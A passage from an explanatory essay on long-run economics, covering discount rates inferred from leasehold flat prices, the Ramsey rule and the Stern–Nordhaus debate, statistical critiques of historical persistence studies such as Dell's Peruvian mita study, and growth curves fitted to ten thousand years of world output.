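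No two flats are identical, so Giglio and colleagues compared similar ones. They used almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013, and about 380,000 private home sales in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. They compared British flats sold in the same small postcode area and the same month, and adjusted for size, age, condition, heating, parking and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

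British flats with 80 to 99 years left on the lease sold for about 16 percent less than similar freeholds, and the longer the lease, the smaller the gap. Flats with more than 700 years left sold for the same price as freeholds. In Singapore, homes with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8 percent less than freeholds, and those with 71 to 85 years left sold for 24 percent less.

### From a price gap to a discount rate

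Suppose a flat earns rent D this year, rents grow at a rate g, and buyers discount at a rate r. The rent in year t is then worth D × e^(−(r−g)t) today, because it has t years to grow and buyers mark it down for the same t years. Adding up every future year gives the freehold price, D/(r − g). Adding up only the years after year N gives the same amount multiplied by e^(−(r−g)N), so

share of a home's value lying beyond year N = e^(−(r−g)N)

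The share of a property's value that comes from rents after year 100 depends only on the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate of rents, g. If the gap is 1.9 percentage points, the share is e^(−1.9), or 15 percent. But Giglio and colleagues estimated that, after inflation, housing had returned at least 6.5 percent a year on average, while rents had grown by at most 0.7 percent. Those estimates imply a gap of at least 5.8 points and a share of at most 0.3 percent.

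The table compares the British price gaps with what each rate predicts for the middle of each range of lease lengths.

| Years left on the lease | Measured price gap | Predicted if r − g = 1.9% | Predicted if r − g = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 1% | almost 0 |
| Over 700 | none | almost 0 | almost 0 |

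A gap of 1.9 percentage points between the discount rate and rent growth fits the prices fairly well, while the gap based on average returns fits them very poorly. Adding rent growth of 0.7 percent gives a discount rate of 2.6 percent for rents a century or more away.

That last addition is an extrapolation, because lease prices reveal only r − g. If buyers expected rents to grow by 2 percent a year for centuries, the same prices would imply a discount rate of 3.9 percent. Nobody asked buyers what growth they expected, but rents in Britain, Singapore and the United States had grown by only about 0.5 percent a year, so buyers would have had to expect a large change.

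Housing returns more than 6 percent on average, yet buyers discount distant rents at 2.6 percent. Both can be true only if buyers discount the next few years' rents much more heavily. In one formula that fits both facts, the discount rate starts above 13 percent and falls towards 1.4 percent as the rents become more distant. The finding gave policymakers an estimate of the discount rate, but it also conflicted with standard theories of asset prices, which predict that the rate stays flat or rises with time.

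### Doubts about the price gap

The discount on shorter leases does not seem to arise because the flats are worse. Worse flats would also rent for less, since tenants have no reason to care how long the landlord's lease is, but Giglio and colleagues found no systematic difference in rent among about 29,000 London flats advertised in 2011 and 2012. Flats on shorter leases also took about as long to sell as others, and leaseholders had nearly the same incomes as freeholders. Lenders dislike leases with less than about 60 years left, but this can hardly explain a discount on a lease with 200 years left, which would not reach that point for 140 years.

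Lease extensions are a more serious complication. Since 1993, most British leaseholders have had the right to add 90 years to a flat's lease at a price agreed with the freeholder or set by a tribunal. Since a test case in 2007, tribunals have used a discount rate of 5 percent for flats, net of growth in house prices. In an example from the housing ministry's *Leasehold enfranchisement valuation rates* (MHCLG, 2026), a flat with 100 years left on its lease is worth £250,000. At 5 percent, the freeholder's claim to the flat when the lease ends is worth £1,901, but the 10 percent price gap observed in the market would make it worth £25,000.

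If a buyer could get £25,000 of extra value for a few thousand pounds, the price gap should mostly disappear. Giglio and colleagues concluded that the right to extend makes their estimate cautious, since short leases would sell for even less without it. It is also possible that many buyers don't know about the right, or dread using it because negotiations reportedly take 6 to 18 months and legal costs can run to tens of thousands of pounds. In that case, part of the gap comes from the trouble of extending a lease.

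Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2018), in *The time value of housing*, avoided the problem by studying sales in the most expensive parts of central London from 1987 to 1992, before most leaseholders could insist on an extension. The discount rate net of rent growth was about 3 percent at 100 years, compared with about 2 percent for the same area in 2004 to 2013. Buyers therefore valued the distant future before the law changed, but less than they did later. At a constant net rate of 3 percent, 5 percent of a home's value comes from the years after year 100, compared with 14 percent at a rate of 2 percent. Bracke and colleagues also report that after 1993, property companies published graphs of how prices vary with lease length, and valuers came to treat them as received wisdom, so some later prices may reflect the graphs as much as the buyers' own patience.

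The best way to deal with differences between flats is to follow the same flat over time. In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025) collected more than 130,000 lease extensions in England and Wales since 2000. They compared each flat's price growth after its extension with that of similar flats without one over the same period, allowing for the value of the right to extend. They estimated a long-run net rate of about 5.2 percent from 2000 to 2006, falling to a low of 2.7 percent in 2024. Their estimates stayed above 1.9 percent throughout, including in the decade that Giglio and colleagues studied.

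At a rate of 5.2 percent, only about half a percent of a home's value lies beyond year 100, and at 2.7 percent almost 7 percent does. That share therefore rose about twelvefold in less than twenty years. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues think the likely cause is a fall in long-term returns on safe investments, which also shows up in bond markets. Whatever the cause, a rate that has changed this much gives little reason to expect the same rate in 2050.

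Officials have not found a single rate either. For the Government Actuary's Department, Ward (2026) reworked the tribunal's 2007 formula in *Leasehold Reform Deferment rates* and got anything from 1.6 to 6.05 percent, depending on the inputs. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, asked for views and received suggestions from 2.25 to 9.75 percent or higher. This evidence may also become scarcer. A bill that entered Parliament in November 2026 would make 990-year extensions cheaper and easier, and a ban on the sale of new leaseholds is expected around 2031, according to MHCLG's *Historic move to dismantle leasehold and transform homeownership* (2026).

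### From homes to the climate

A government can't simply apply the discount rate for distant rents to climate policy, because that rate also reflects risk. House prices fall in wars and financial crises, when people most need the money, so buyers demand a higher return from a home than from a safe asset. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) asked in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* whether cutting emissions carries the same kind of risk.

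The right discount rate for cutting emissions depends on when warming does the most harm. If warming is like a rare disaster that makes everyone poorer, cutting emissions works like insurance, with the largest benefits when people are poor. People should then accept a lower return from it than from a safe investment, so the 2.6 percent rate for housing is an upper limit. But in the DICE model, damage is a share of output, so cutting emissions brings the largest benefits after the economy has boomed, and the rate should be higher than for a safe investment. Both views are plausible, and lease prices can't show which is right.

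The 2021 paper does show that house buyers take some account of climate risk. It measured the share of property listings in four coastal American states that mentioned things like hurricanes and flood zones. When that share doubled, homes that a six-foot rise in the sea would flood lost 2 to 3 percent of their value relative to similar homes nearby. This links housing to climate change, but it does not come close to showing that a flat in London is as risky as a wind farm or a sea wall.

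### The Ramsey rule

Economists who would rather build the rate from its parts use a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and philosopher who wrote about how much a nation should save in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of average consumption, whereas in the lease formula it was the growth of rents. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Weitzman's fat-tail example used an η of 2. The letter δ (delta) is the yearly percentage by which we discount people's welfare merely because it comes later.

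After t years of growth, people are e^(gt) times as rich as we are, so an extra pound is worth e^(−ηgt) times as much to them as it is to us. Discounting their welfare because it comes later multiplies this by e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which gives the formula's discount rate of δ + ηg.

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. In the 2016 version of DICE, δ is 1.5 percent and η is 1.45. With growth of 1.9 percent, that gives about 4.3 percent.

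Future growth, one of the three terms in the Ramsey rule, is a matter of fact, though nobody knows yet what it will be. The other two terms are ambiguous. Economists can measure how impatient people are about their own lives, but how much a government should care about people who are not yet born is a moral question. Economists can also measure η by how much people pay to avoid risk. But η also determines how much a pound for a rich generation should count against a pound for a poorer one, and people's attitudes to risk don't settle that.

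### Whether markets can settle a moral question

Ramsey thought that counting later enjoyments for less was "ethically indefensible". Stern agreed, and kept δ above zero only because humanity might not survive. His rate of 0.1 percent a year implies about a one in ten chance of extinction within a century. The philosopher John Broome argues that it can be right to count a future loaf of bread for less if the person eating it will be rich, but that a person's wellbeing doesn't matter less because she was born later. He also objects to relying on market rates, because future people take no part in today's markets.

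Lease prices measure what distant housing is worth to the people trading it now, not what those people owe to the people who will live in it. A buyer in 2010 might pay extra for the years after 2110 without caring about anyone alive then, if she expects that she can sell the flat in 2030 to someone who expects to sell it in 2050.

Nordhaus takes the opposite position, that the discount rate should match the returns people actually get. His best argument is that this would benefit future people. If investments return 4 percent, spending more than $390 today to give someone a million dollars in 200 years is a mistake, because investing the same money would leave that person richer. The argument is sound if three assumptions about the distant future hold: the 4 percent return lasts for two centuries, everyone in between leaves the money alone, and money can make up for whatever warming destroys.

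Nordhaus also criticized Stern's numbers with an example in which warming costs 0.1 percent of the world's consumption every year, starting in 2200. With Stern's values, preventing this loss would be worth about four-fifths of the world's consumption in 2007. With a δ of 1.5 percent and the same η, it would be worth less than half a percent. Few people would agree to pay the larger amount. But keeping Stern's δ and raising η from 1 to 2 also lowers the figure to about half a percent, without giving future people's welfare less weight. The example is therefore a good objection to Stern's combination of numbers, but a weaker one to treating generations equally.

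Market data don't produce a single discount rate either. Nordhaus's 4 percent is an estimate of the average return on capital, while Giglio and colleagues estimated 2.6 percent from lease prices. In *Discounting the distant future*, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2023) used more than a century of bond prices and inflation to estimate long-run rates of 1.7 percent for Britain and 2.2 percent for the United States. The British estimate is statistically hard to distinguish from Stern's 1.4 percent. A million dollars in 200 years is worth about $34,000 today at 1.7 percent, nearly ninety times as much as at 4 percent. Choosing among these markets means deciding how risky the benefit is, and partly whose preferences should count.

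Experts disagree less about the rate than about its parts. A survey of 197 experts by Moritz Drupp and colleagues found an average recommended long-term rate of 2.25 percent, according to the 2021 paper on climate and real estate. The most common answer for δ was zero, although the average was about 1 percent. Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers and published the results in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The agreement is useful to a government that needs a number, but it is weak evidence that the number is right, because incompatible arguments for the same rate can't all be sound.

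Some critics conclude that the discount rate, the central number in long-range economics, is a matter of ethics. They are about half right, because someone who had settled every moral question would still need a forecast of growth. The Ramsey rule allows a rough comparison of the two influences. If growth is 1.9 percent, a million dollars in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today with Stern's δ and η and about $15,500 with those in DICE, a ninefold difference. With Stern's values and growth of 0.9 to 2.7 percent, the two-in-three range that Müller and colleagues forecast for the rich world, the million dollars is worth about $370,000 at the low end and about $63,000 at the high end, a sixfold difference.

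### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

In 1998 Weitzman gave a reason to use lower discount rates for more distant benefits that doesn't depend on anyone's view of future generations. Suppose we don't know whether the right rate is 1 or 4 percent, and think each equally likely. A million dollars in 200 years is worth $137,000 today at 1 percent and $390 at 4 percent. The average is about $68,500, which is what a single rate of about 1.35 percent would give. The equivalent rate is about 2.4 percent for a benefit 10 years away and about 1.65 percent for one 100 years away. The further ahead we look, the less the high rate contributes to the average, so the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest one that might be right.

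Weitzman later asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred discount rate. Their answers averaged about 4 percent but varied so widely that his method produced a schedule of rates falling from about 4 percent in the first few years to about zero after 300 years.

The French economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging what an investment grows to, instead of what a future benefit is worth today, gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to $7.30 at 1 percent and to about $2,550 at 4 percent. The average is about $1,280, which corresponds to a rate of 3.6 percent. By this reasoning the rate should rise towards the highest one possible. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle by including how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case, which both calculations had left out. The rate then fell towards the lowest possibility again.

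The argument also depends on how long high or low rates persist. If the rate were set randomly at 1 or 4 percent each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the equivalent rate would stay near 2.5 percent indefinitely. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (2013) shows that, for a given average interest rate and usual spread, the long-run rate could be anything below the average, depending on how persistent the movements are. Even a hundred years of bond prices contain too few long swings to measure that persistence well.

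### What governments do

Several governments, including those of Britain, France, Norway and Denmark, have adopted declining discount rates. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) gives the British schedule, which starts at 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, falls to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125, and ends at 1 percent after 300 years. On this schedule, a benefit of £1 million in 125 years is worth about £27,000 today, twice as much as at a constant 3.5 percent.

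Britain and France used discount rates of 3.5 and 4 percent for benefits in the next few decades. The 2021 paper on climate and real estate argues that these rates are too high for climate policy. If climate disasters do most of their damage when they strike, and economies then adapt, protection in those decades is the most valuable, and its discount rate should be below the 1 to 2 percent return on safe investments. For benefits more than a century away, both approaches give rates of around 2 percent.

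In the United States, the choice of discount rate has changed with the administration. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced its standard rates of 3 and 7 percent with 2 percent, citing the fall in returns on government bonds. That year the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the social cost of carbon at $120 a ton with a starting rate of 2.5 percent, $190 with 2 percent and $340 with 1.5 percent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office to bring back the old rates. A million dollars of benefits a century away is worth about $138,000 today at 2 percent, $52,000 at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent.

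## Tracing effects across centuries of history

The forecasts and prices discussed so far concern the future. The past is an easier test because we know how it turned out. If economists can't separate one cause from everything that varied with it across three centuries of recorded history, they have little hope of doing so for the next century.

A persistence study traces a present-day difference between places to an event centuries ago. Leading economics journals have published dozens of them since 2000, including studies that link medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazis and the slave trade to incomes in Africa today.

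### Settler deaths and the wealth of former colonies

Countries where the law protects property from seizure are richer on average, but this doesn't show that secure property makes them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts, and experts who score a country's institutions may rate them higher because the country is rich. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, tried to get around this problem with an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that change. For example, if an ice-cream seller sets her price by tossing a coin, the toss can serve as an instrument because it changes her price but not the weather, which also affects sales.

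Their instrument was the death rate that European settlers faced in each colony. Where settlers were likely to survive, as in New Zealand, many came and demanded the property rights and limits on government they knew from home. Where most would soon die, few came, and the colonial powers set up regimes to extract gold, crops or taxes from the inhabitants. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 72 percent of its European settlers died. A British committee dropped a plan to send convicts to an island in the Gambia River because too many would die there, and the government sent them to Australia instead. After independence, new rulers tended to keep the institutions they had inherited.

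Acemoglu and colleagues took most of their death rates from the historian Philip Curtin's work on soldiers, and filled gaps in Latin America with the deaths of bishops. For present-day institutions, they used a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. Among 64 former colonies, a doubling of the settler death rate went with a score about 0.42 points lower and an income per person about a third lower in 1995. If the whole difference in income came through institutions, then

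effect of institutions on income = effect of mortality on income ÷ effect of mortality on institutions

By this estimate, income is about two and a half times as high for each extra point on the score. Giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could therefore raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile's income was more than eleven times Nigeria's.

Comparing incomes and scores directly, without an instrument, gives a smaller effect, with each extra point multiplying income by about 1.7. That is odd, because if wealth also improves institutions, the direct comparison should overstate the effect. The paper's explanation is that the score measures institutions crudely, and random error in a measure weakens its apparent link to anything else.

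The calculation assumes that old death rates affect present incomes only through institutions. But the diseases that killed settlers may also keep countries poor today. Acemoglu and colleagues answered that malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths, and that local adults had largely acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local troops serving with the British army died each year, compared with 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British troops. The local rate was lower than the rate among British troops in Britain. Allowing for present-day malaria reduced the estimated effect of institutions by about a quarter, and leaving out Africa reduced it by more than a third, but it stayed clearly above zero. These checks can't prove the assumption, because settlers also brought schooling and trading links, which could affect incomes today.

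### The dispute over the death rates

The economist David Albouy examined the death rates in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development: An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data* (2008). He found that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned rates from other countries, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, many of whom were on campaign, in a way he thought favoured the hypothesis.

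Random errors in the death rates would not bias the result, as Acemoglu and colleagues had pointed out in 2001, but errors that favour their hypothesis would. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer robust. The formula divides by the strength of that link, so if it might be zero, the effect of institutions might be almost any size.

In their 2011 reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson agreed that a few extremely high death rates could distort the results, but reported that limiting their influence made the link stronger. They objected that Albouy would discard all the Latin American data and much of the African, almost 60 percent of the sample, and that he had classified campaigns inconsistently. In 2001, they had already found that their results changed little if they left out the borrowed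 rates or used death rates for sailors instead of bishops.

They have a point, since dropping more than half of a small sample would weaken almost any result. But some of their own results were already fragile. The link was weaker within Africa, and when they controlled for latitude and continent together, it fell by almost half and was barely significant. The remaining disagreement is largely about which old military and church records to trust. Historians can keep working on that, but there are no records yet for 2100.

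### A boundary in the Andes

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) studied a forced-labour system that the Spanish government imposed on Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. The mita required more than 200 indigenous communities to send one-seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Every community inside a boundary had to send the same share, and communities outside it sent nobody.

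Dell used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing districts close to the boundary on either side. The method assumes that everything else changes gradually across the land. Incomes might rise steadily from south to north, but they should not jump at an old administrative line unless the line itself affected them.

The method would fail if Spanish officials had drawn the line around places that were already poor. They chose communities by elevation and distance from the mines, and much of the boundary runs along steep mountainsides where the landscape and the population change abruptly. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where elevation and the share of indigenous households are similar on both sides, and left out Cusco, the former Inca capital. She also found that the tribute rates officials set for each community in 1572, based on what they thought it could pay,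 were about the same on both sides of the future boundary.

In 2001, nearly 190 years after the mita ended, households inside its boundary consumed about 25 percent less than those outside. Stunted growth among children aged six to nine was about 6 percentage points more common inside the boundary, in a region where 40 percent were stunted. The stunting result is more secure. Dell controlled for location in three ways, and the consumption gap was not statistically significant in the most flexible one, which uses latitude and longitude together. The consumption data came from a household survey covering at most 71 districts. The stunting estimates used a height census covering up to 289 districts, and 11 of the 12 main estimates were significant.

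Dell also investigated how the effect lasted. Spain discouraged large estates in mita districts because landowners competed with the mines for workers. Estates grew outside the boundary instead, and their owners had secure titles and the political connections to get roads built. Inside it, the new Peruvian state abolished communal ownership soon after the mita ended but did not give peasants enforceable titles, and decades of land seizures and revolts followed. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but the roads remained. Paved roads reach 40 percent of the districts outside the boundary and 18 percent of those inside, where farmers are also less likely to sell their crops.

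Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, repeated the comparison with data from 2001 to 2019, which included 25 times as many households near the boundary. Their estimate implies a consumption gap of about 26 percent, almost exactly what Dell found. They describe the gap as about 30 percent, a fifth larger than Dell's, but that figure is a difference in logarithms. The gap therefore persisted in the new surveys, although a flaw in the boundary itself would affect both studies equally.

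### When neighbours resemble each other

Persistence studies persuaded many readers because their statistics looked overwhelming. Economists often judge an estimate by its t statistic, which is the estimate divided by a measure of its likely random error. A t statistic above about 2 is conventionally called significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 20. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4 or 5. A researcher who tries enough variables might get a result past 2, but is unlikely to reach 5 that way.

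Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, suspected that geography explained these values. The usual calculation treats each place as a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Schötz made the same objection to counting German regions separately in the climate data.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem by simulating 250 towns scattered over a square. They gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome" that were similar in nearby towns but unrelated to each other. The t statistic should have been above 2 in about 5 percent of the simulations, but it was above 2 in 38 percent and above 4 in 8 percent. When nearby towns are that similar, 250 towns give about as precise an estimate of an average as 12 independent towns would.

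Broad geographical trends also make it hard to identify causes. Many things in Italy change steadily from north to south, so two Italian variables will often be correlated even if neither affects the other.

### Testing the studies against noise

In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) took 27 published studies and replaced the historical variable in each with spatial noise, meaning random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. In most cases, the noise explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable could still "explain" the noise at high levels of significance. A year later, in *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly found that simple adjustments for geographical trends typically cut the effects in 25 studies by more than half.

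Conley and Kelly then examined one leading result from each of 30 studies. In their original form, 29 were significant at the 5 percent level. With simple controls for location, such as world region or latitude and longitude, 20 remained significant.

Another test applied the original methods to artificial histories with the same spatial pattern as the real ones. A sound method should find a significant effect in about 5 percent of these, but the typical study's method found one in 27 percent.

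For their main test, Conley and Kelly removed smooth geographical patterns from the data, divided each map into a few large areas, usually four, and treated each area as roughly one independent piece of evidence. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level. One relates the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to local incomes, and the other how folktales treat tricksters to how much people trust each other.

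Neither of the two studies described above passed the test. The t statistic for the link between settler mortality and institutions fell from about 4 to 1.5, which adds to Albouy's doubts about that link. Conley and Kelly estimated that chance would produce a mita effect on consumption as large as the one Dell found about one time in five.

### What the failures mean

Conley and Kelly say they have not disproved any study. The effects may be as large as proponents think or as trivial as most historians suspect, they write, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

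Defenders of the studies can object to this test on several grounds. A test based on four areas requires a t statistic of about 3.2 instead of 2, so it will miss many real effects. It also covers only one result per study, while most of the studies offer several kinds of evidence. For Peru, Conley and Kelly tested the effect on household consumption, which Dell had already found to be uncertain when she used latitude and longitude. They did not test the effect on children's stunting, for which she had far more data. A statistical test of consumption also does not weaken the evidence from colonial records on estates and land titles.

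The boundary design also offers some protection, because if neighbours normally resemble each other, a sudden difference between those on either side of a line is harder to dismiss. But there is only one boundary, so surveying 25 times as many households along it does not produce 25 times as much independent evidence.

Conley and Kelly also estimated the effects separately for different parts of each map. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one part. The comparison is rough because they had to leave out many of the original control variables. Still, a historical cause that helps one region and harms another is a poor guide to places outside the study, or to other centuries.

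The critique weakens comparisons of whole countries, such as the study of settler mortality, more than it weakens the mita study. The Peruvian evidence combines a sharp boundary, a check on conditions before the mita began, a second outcome with more data and a documented route from cause to effect.

### From past effects to future ones

Economists can estimate the size of some effects that last for centuries. The mita was a forced labour system that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia in 1573. Dell's main estimates for districts within 50 kilometres of its boundary put consumption 20 to 28 percent lower inside it. These causal estimates span more than 400 years, so critics are wrong to think that causal evidence can never cover such long periods of the past.

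But a persistence study measures a difference between places, and a forecast also needs the level of income. Someone in 1812 who knew the exact effect of the mita would still have had almost no idea how rich Peruvians would be in 2001. An economy growing at 2 percent a year makes up a 25 percent shortfall in about 15 years. Peru's output per person roughly doubled during the boom of the early 2000s, and households on both sides of the old boundary became richer.

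Nobody in 1812 could have known the effect, because it depended on later decisions. A forecaster would have had to foresee the failure to give peasants secure titles, the landowners' lobbying, twentieth-century road-building and the land reform of the 1970s. Economic theory would not have helped much either. According to a well-known theory, large colonial estates made Latin America poorer because unequal societies invest less in schools and roads, yet in southern Peru the districts with more estates ended up better off.

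The effects also last only as long as something sustains them. Peru introduced cash payments for poor families with school-age children in 2005, and later a pension for the elderly poor. Agüero and Campanario found that from 2013, when both programmes were paying out, the difference in extreme poverty across the boundary was no longer statistically significant. Nor did income differ significantly across the boundary among households whose heads were born in the 1990s. They attribute this to the payments, although other things were changing in Peru too. Settler mortality likewise shaped colonies only until Europeans learned to prevent malaria and yellow fever. An 1850 forecast that applied the same relation to later colonies would have been wrong within a few decades.

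Persistence studies are also of little help in predicting which present events will matter, because researchers choose past events that seem to have left a mark. A forecaster would need to know what share of all laws, wars and taxes still had measurable effects after two centuries, including the many that nobody has thought worth studying. Even correct studies of promising cases can't provide that figure.

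## Growth curves fitted to ten thousand years of output

The statistical projections of income used data from 1900 onwards, after growth had already sped up. Other researchers have fitted curves to world output over ten thousand years or more. A record that long includes plagues, the fall of empires and the beginnings of farming and industry, so a pattern that held throughout would pass the test Kuznets proposed for trends. But nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so economists have had to estimate it from very little evidence.

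### Estimating output that nobody measured

The British economist Angus Maddison spent decades compiling output statistics for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then extended them back to AD 1. For most early societies he assumed an income close to subsistence, which he put at $400 a year in 1990 prices. He then filled in incomes for the centuries between these early estimates and the first real data. Multiplying income by population gives output.

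The population figures are also rough. Many come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who used Roman and Chinese censuses where they could and archaeology for earlier periods. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes them as saying that they had "not often" made up numbers.

In 1998 the American economic historian Brad De Long used a different method to estimate average incomes back to one million BC. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of income per person went with an extra percentage point of yearly world population growth. De Long applied this relation to estimates of ancient population growth. But people in the nineteenth century were escaping subsistence, and the relation may not hold for people who were not. De Long's estimates show average income rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's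 later figures show it falling from $467 to $453.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, combined Maddison's incomes with the population estimates in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His main series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people on $400 each, for a total output of $1.6 billion. By 1820 output is $741 billion, about 460 times as much.

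### Clark's review of Maddison

In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's book *Contours of the World Economy*, Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, called all the book's figures for years before 1820 "fictions". He pointed out that 26 of the 27 incomes Maddison listed for the year 1000 lay between $400 and $450. In Maddison's figures, five European countries, including Finland and Switzerland, had exactly the same growth rate from 1500 to 1820. If Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his estimates would have shown no growth in income between AD 1 and 1820.

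Clark also argued that $400 was far too low. By his calculation, it would buy about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day and nothing else. Anthropologists have recorded a median intake of 2,340 among surviving hunter-gatherers and simple farmers. In a society with an average income of $400, an unskilled worker would earn about 1.5 kilograms of bread a day, while English farm labourers in the 1440s earned about 9.

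The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson defended Maddison in *The Malthus delusion*, accusing Clark of dismissing painstaking work because it contradicted Clark's own theory that incomes stagnated before 1800. Clark did hold that theory, but his objection to the $400 doesn't depend on it, because people who eat 2,340 kilocalories a day cannot be living on 1,500.

The Maddison Project, which continues the database, has since replaced some of the weakest figures. Its estimates for France from 1280 use wages and prices in sources such as the building records of Chartres Cathedral, the kind of evidence Clark had criticized Maddison for rejecting. But its 2014 update revised incomes in Western Europe without giving new world totals, so Roodman kept Maddison's.

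The subsistence assumption matters much more for the history of living standards than for total output. Total output in Roodman's series rises 460-fold by 1820, with population growing about 250-fold and income per person less than doubling. If income per person had started at $700, total output would still have risen about 265-fold. A curve fitted to total output therefore depends mainly on the population estimates.

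### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave an influential explanation of why economic growth might speed up as the world's population grows. Kremer started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. If each person is equally likely to invent something however large the population is, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves.

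Kremer added Thomas Malthus's assumption that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population improves technology faster, which makes the population grow faster, so its growth rate should be proportional to its size.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that population grew by about 0.52 percent a year for each billion people alive. At that rate, the population of about 425 million in 1500 would have grown by 0.22 percent a year. In the estimates, it grew by 0.25 percent a year over the following century.

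His most interesting evidence comes from comparing isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on the world totals. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars. Mainland Australia had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmania lacked, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If land area made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be one in 120.

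Kremer's comparison of regions is a real test because the regions developed separately. But there are only five, and they also differed in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. His equation predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, whereas his data gave 0.36.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose that output Y grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

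Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises with output. In Kremer's simplest model, b is 1, with population in place of output.

To find the path of output, we collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from today's output, Y₀:

1/Y^b = 1/Y₀^b − abt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and when 1/Y^b is zero, Y is infinite. This happens after

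t* = 1/(abY₀^b) = 1/(b × today's growth rate)

because aY₀^b is today's growth rate. If b is 1 and the economy is growing at 2 percent a year, output becomes infinite in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take only 50 years.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. At the start of 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and population growth had halved since its 1968 peak of 2.1 percent a year.

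### Roodman's version with chance included

Roodman wanted to know whether the infinity came only from fitting a smooth curve to an uneven history. He added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. His equation then gives a probability distribution for output at each date.

Fitting the model to output since 10,000 BC gave an estimate of 0.55 for b. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Other choices of sample moved the median to between 2041 and 2060. Allowing for chance did not remove the prediction of infinite output, since the probability under the model that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

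Errors in the ancient data matter less here than we might expect. When Roodman cut the earliest outputs by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by less, the median moved only to 2050. Multiplying the earliest figures by 2.7 moved it to 2043. But these checks shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they don't show what would happen if the estimate for a single century were badly wrong.

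The model also fits some periods poorly. When it was fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of its simulations. It also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, then repeatedly overestimated it in recent decades. Roodman took this as a sign that the growth of the nineteenth century broke with the past.

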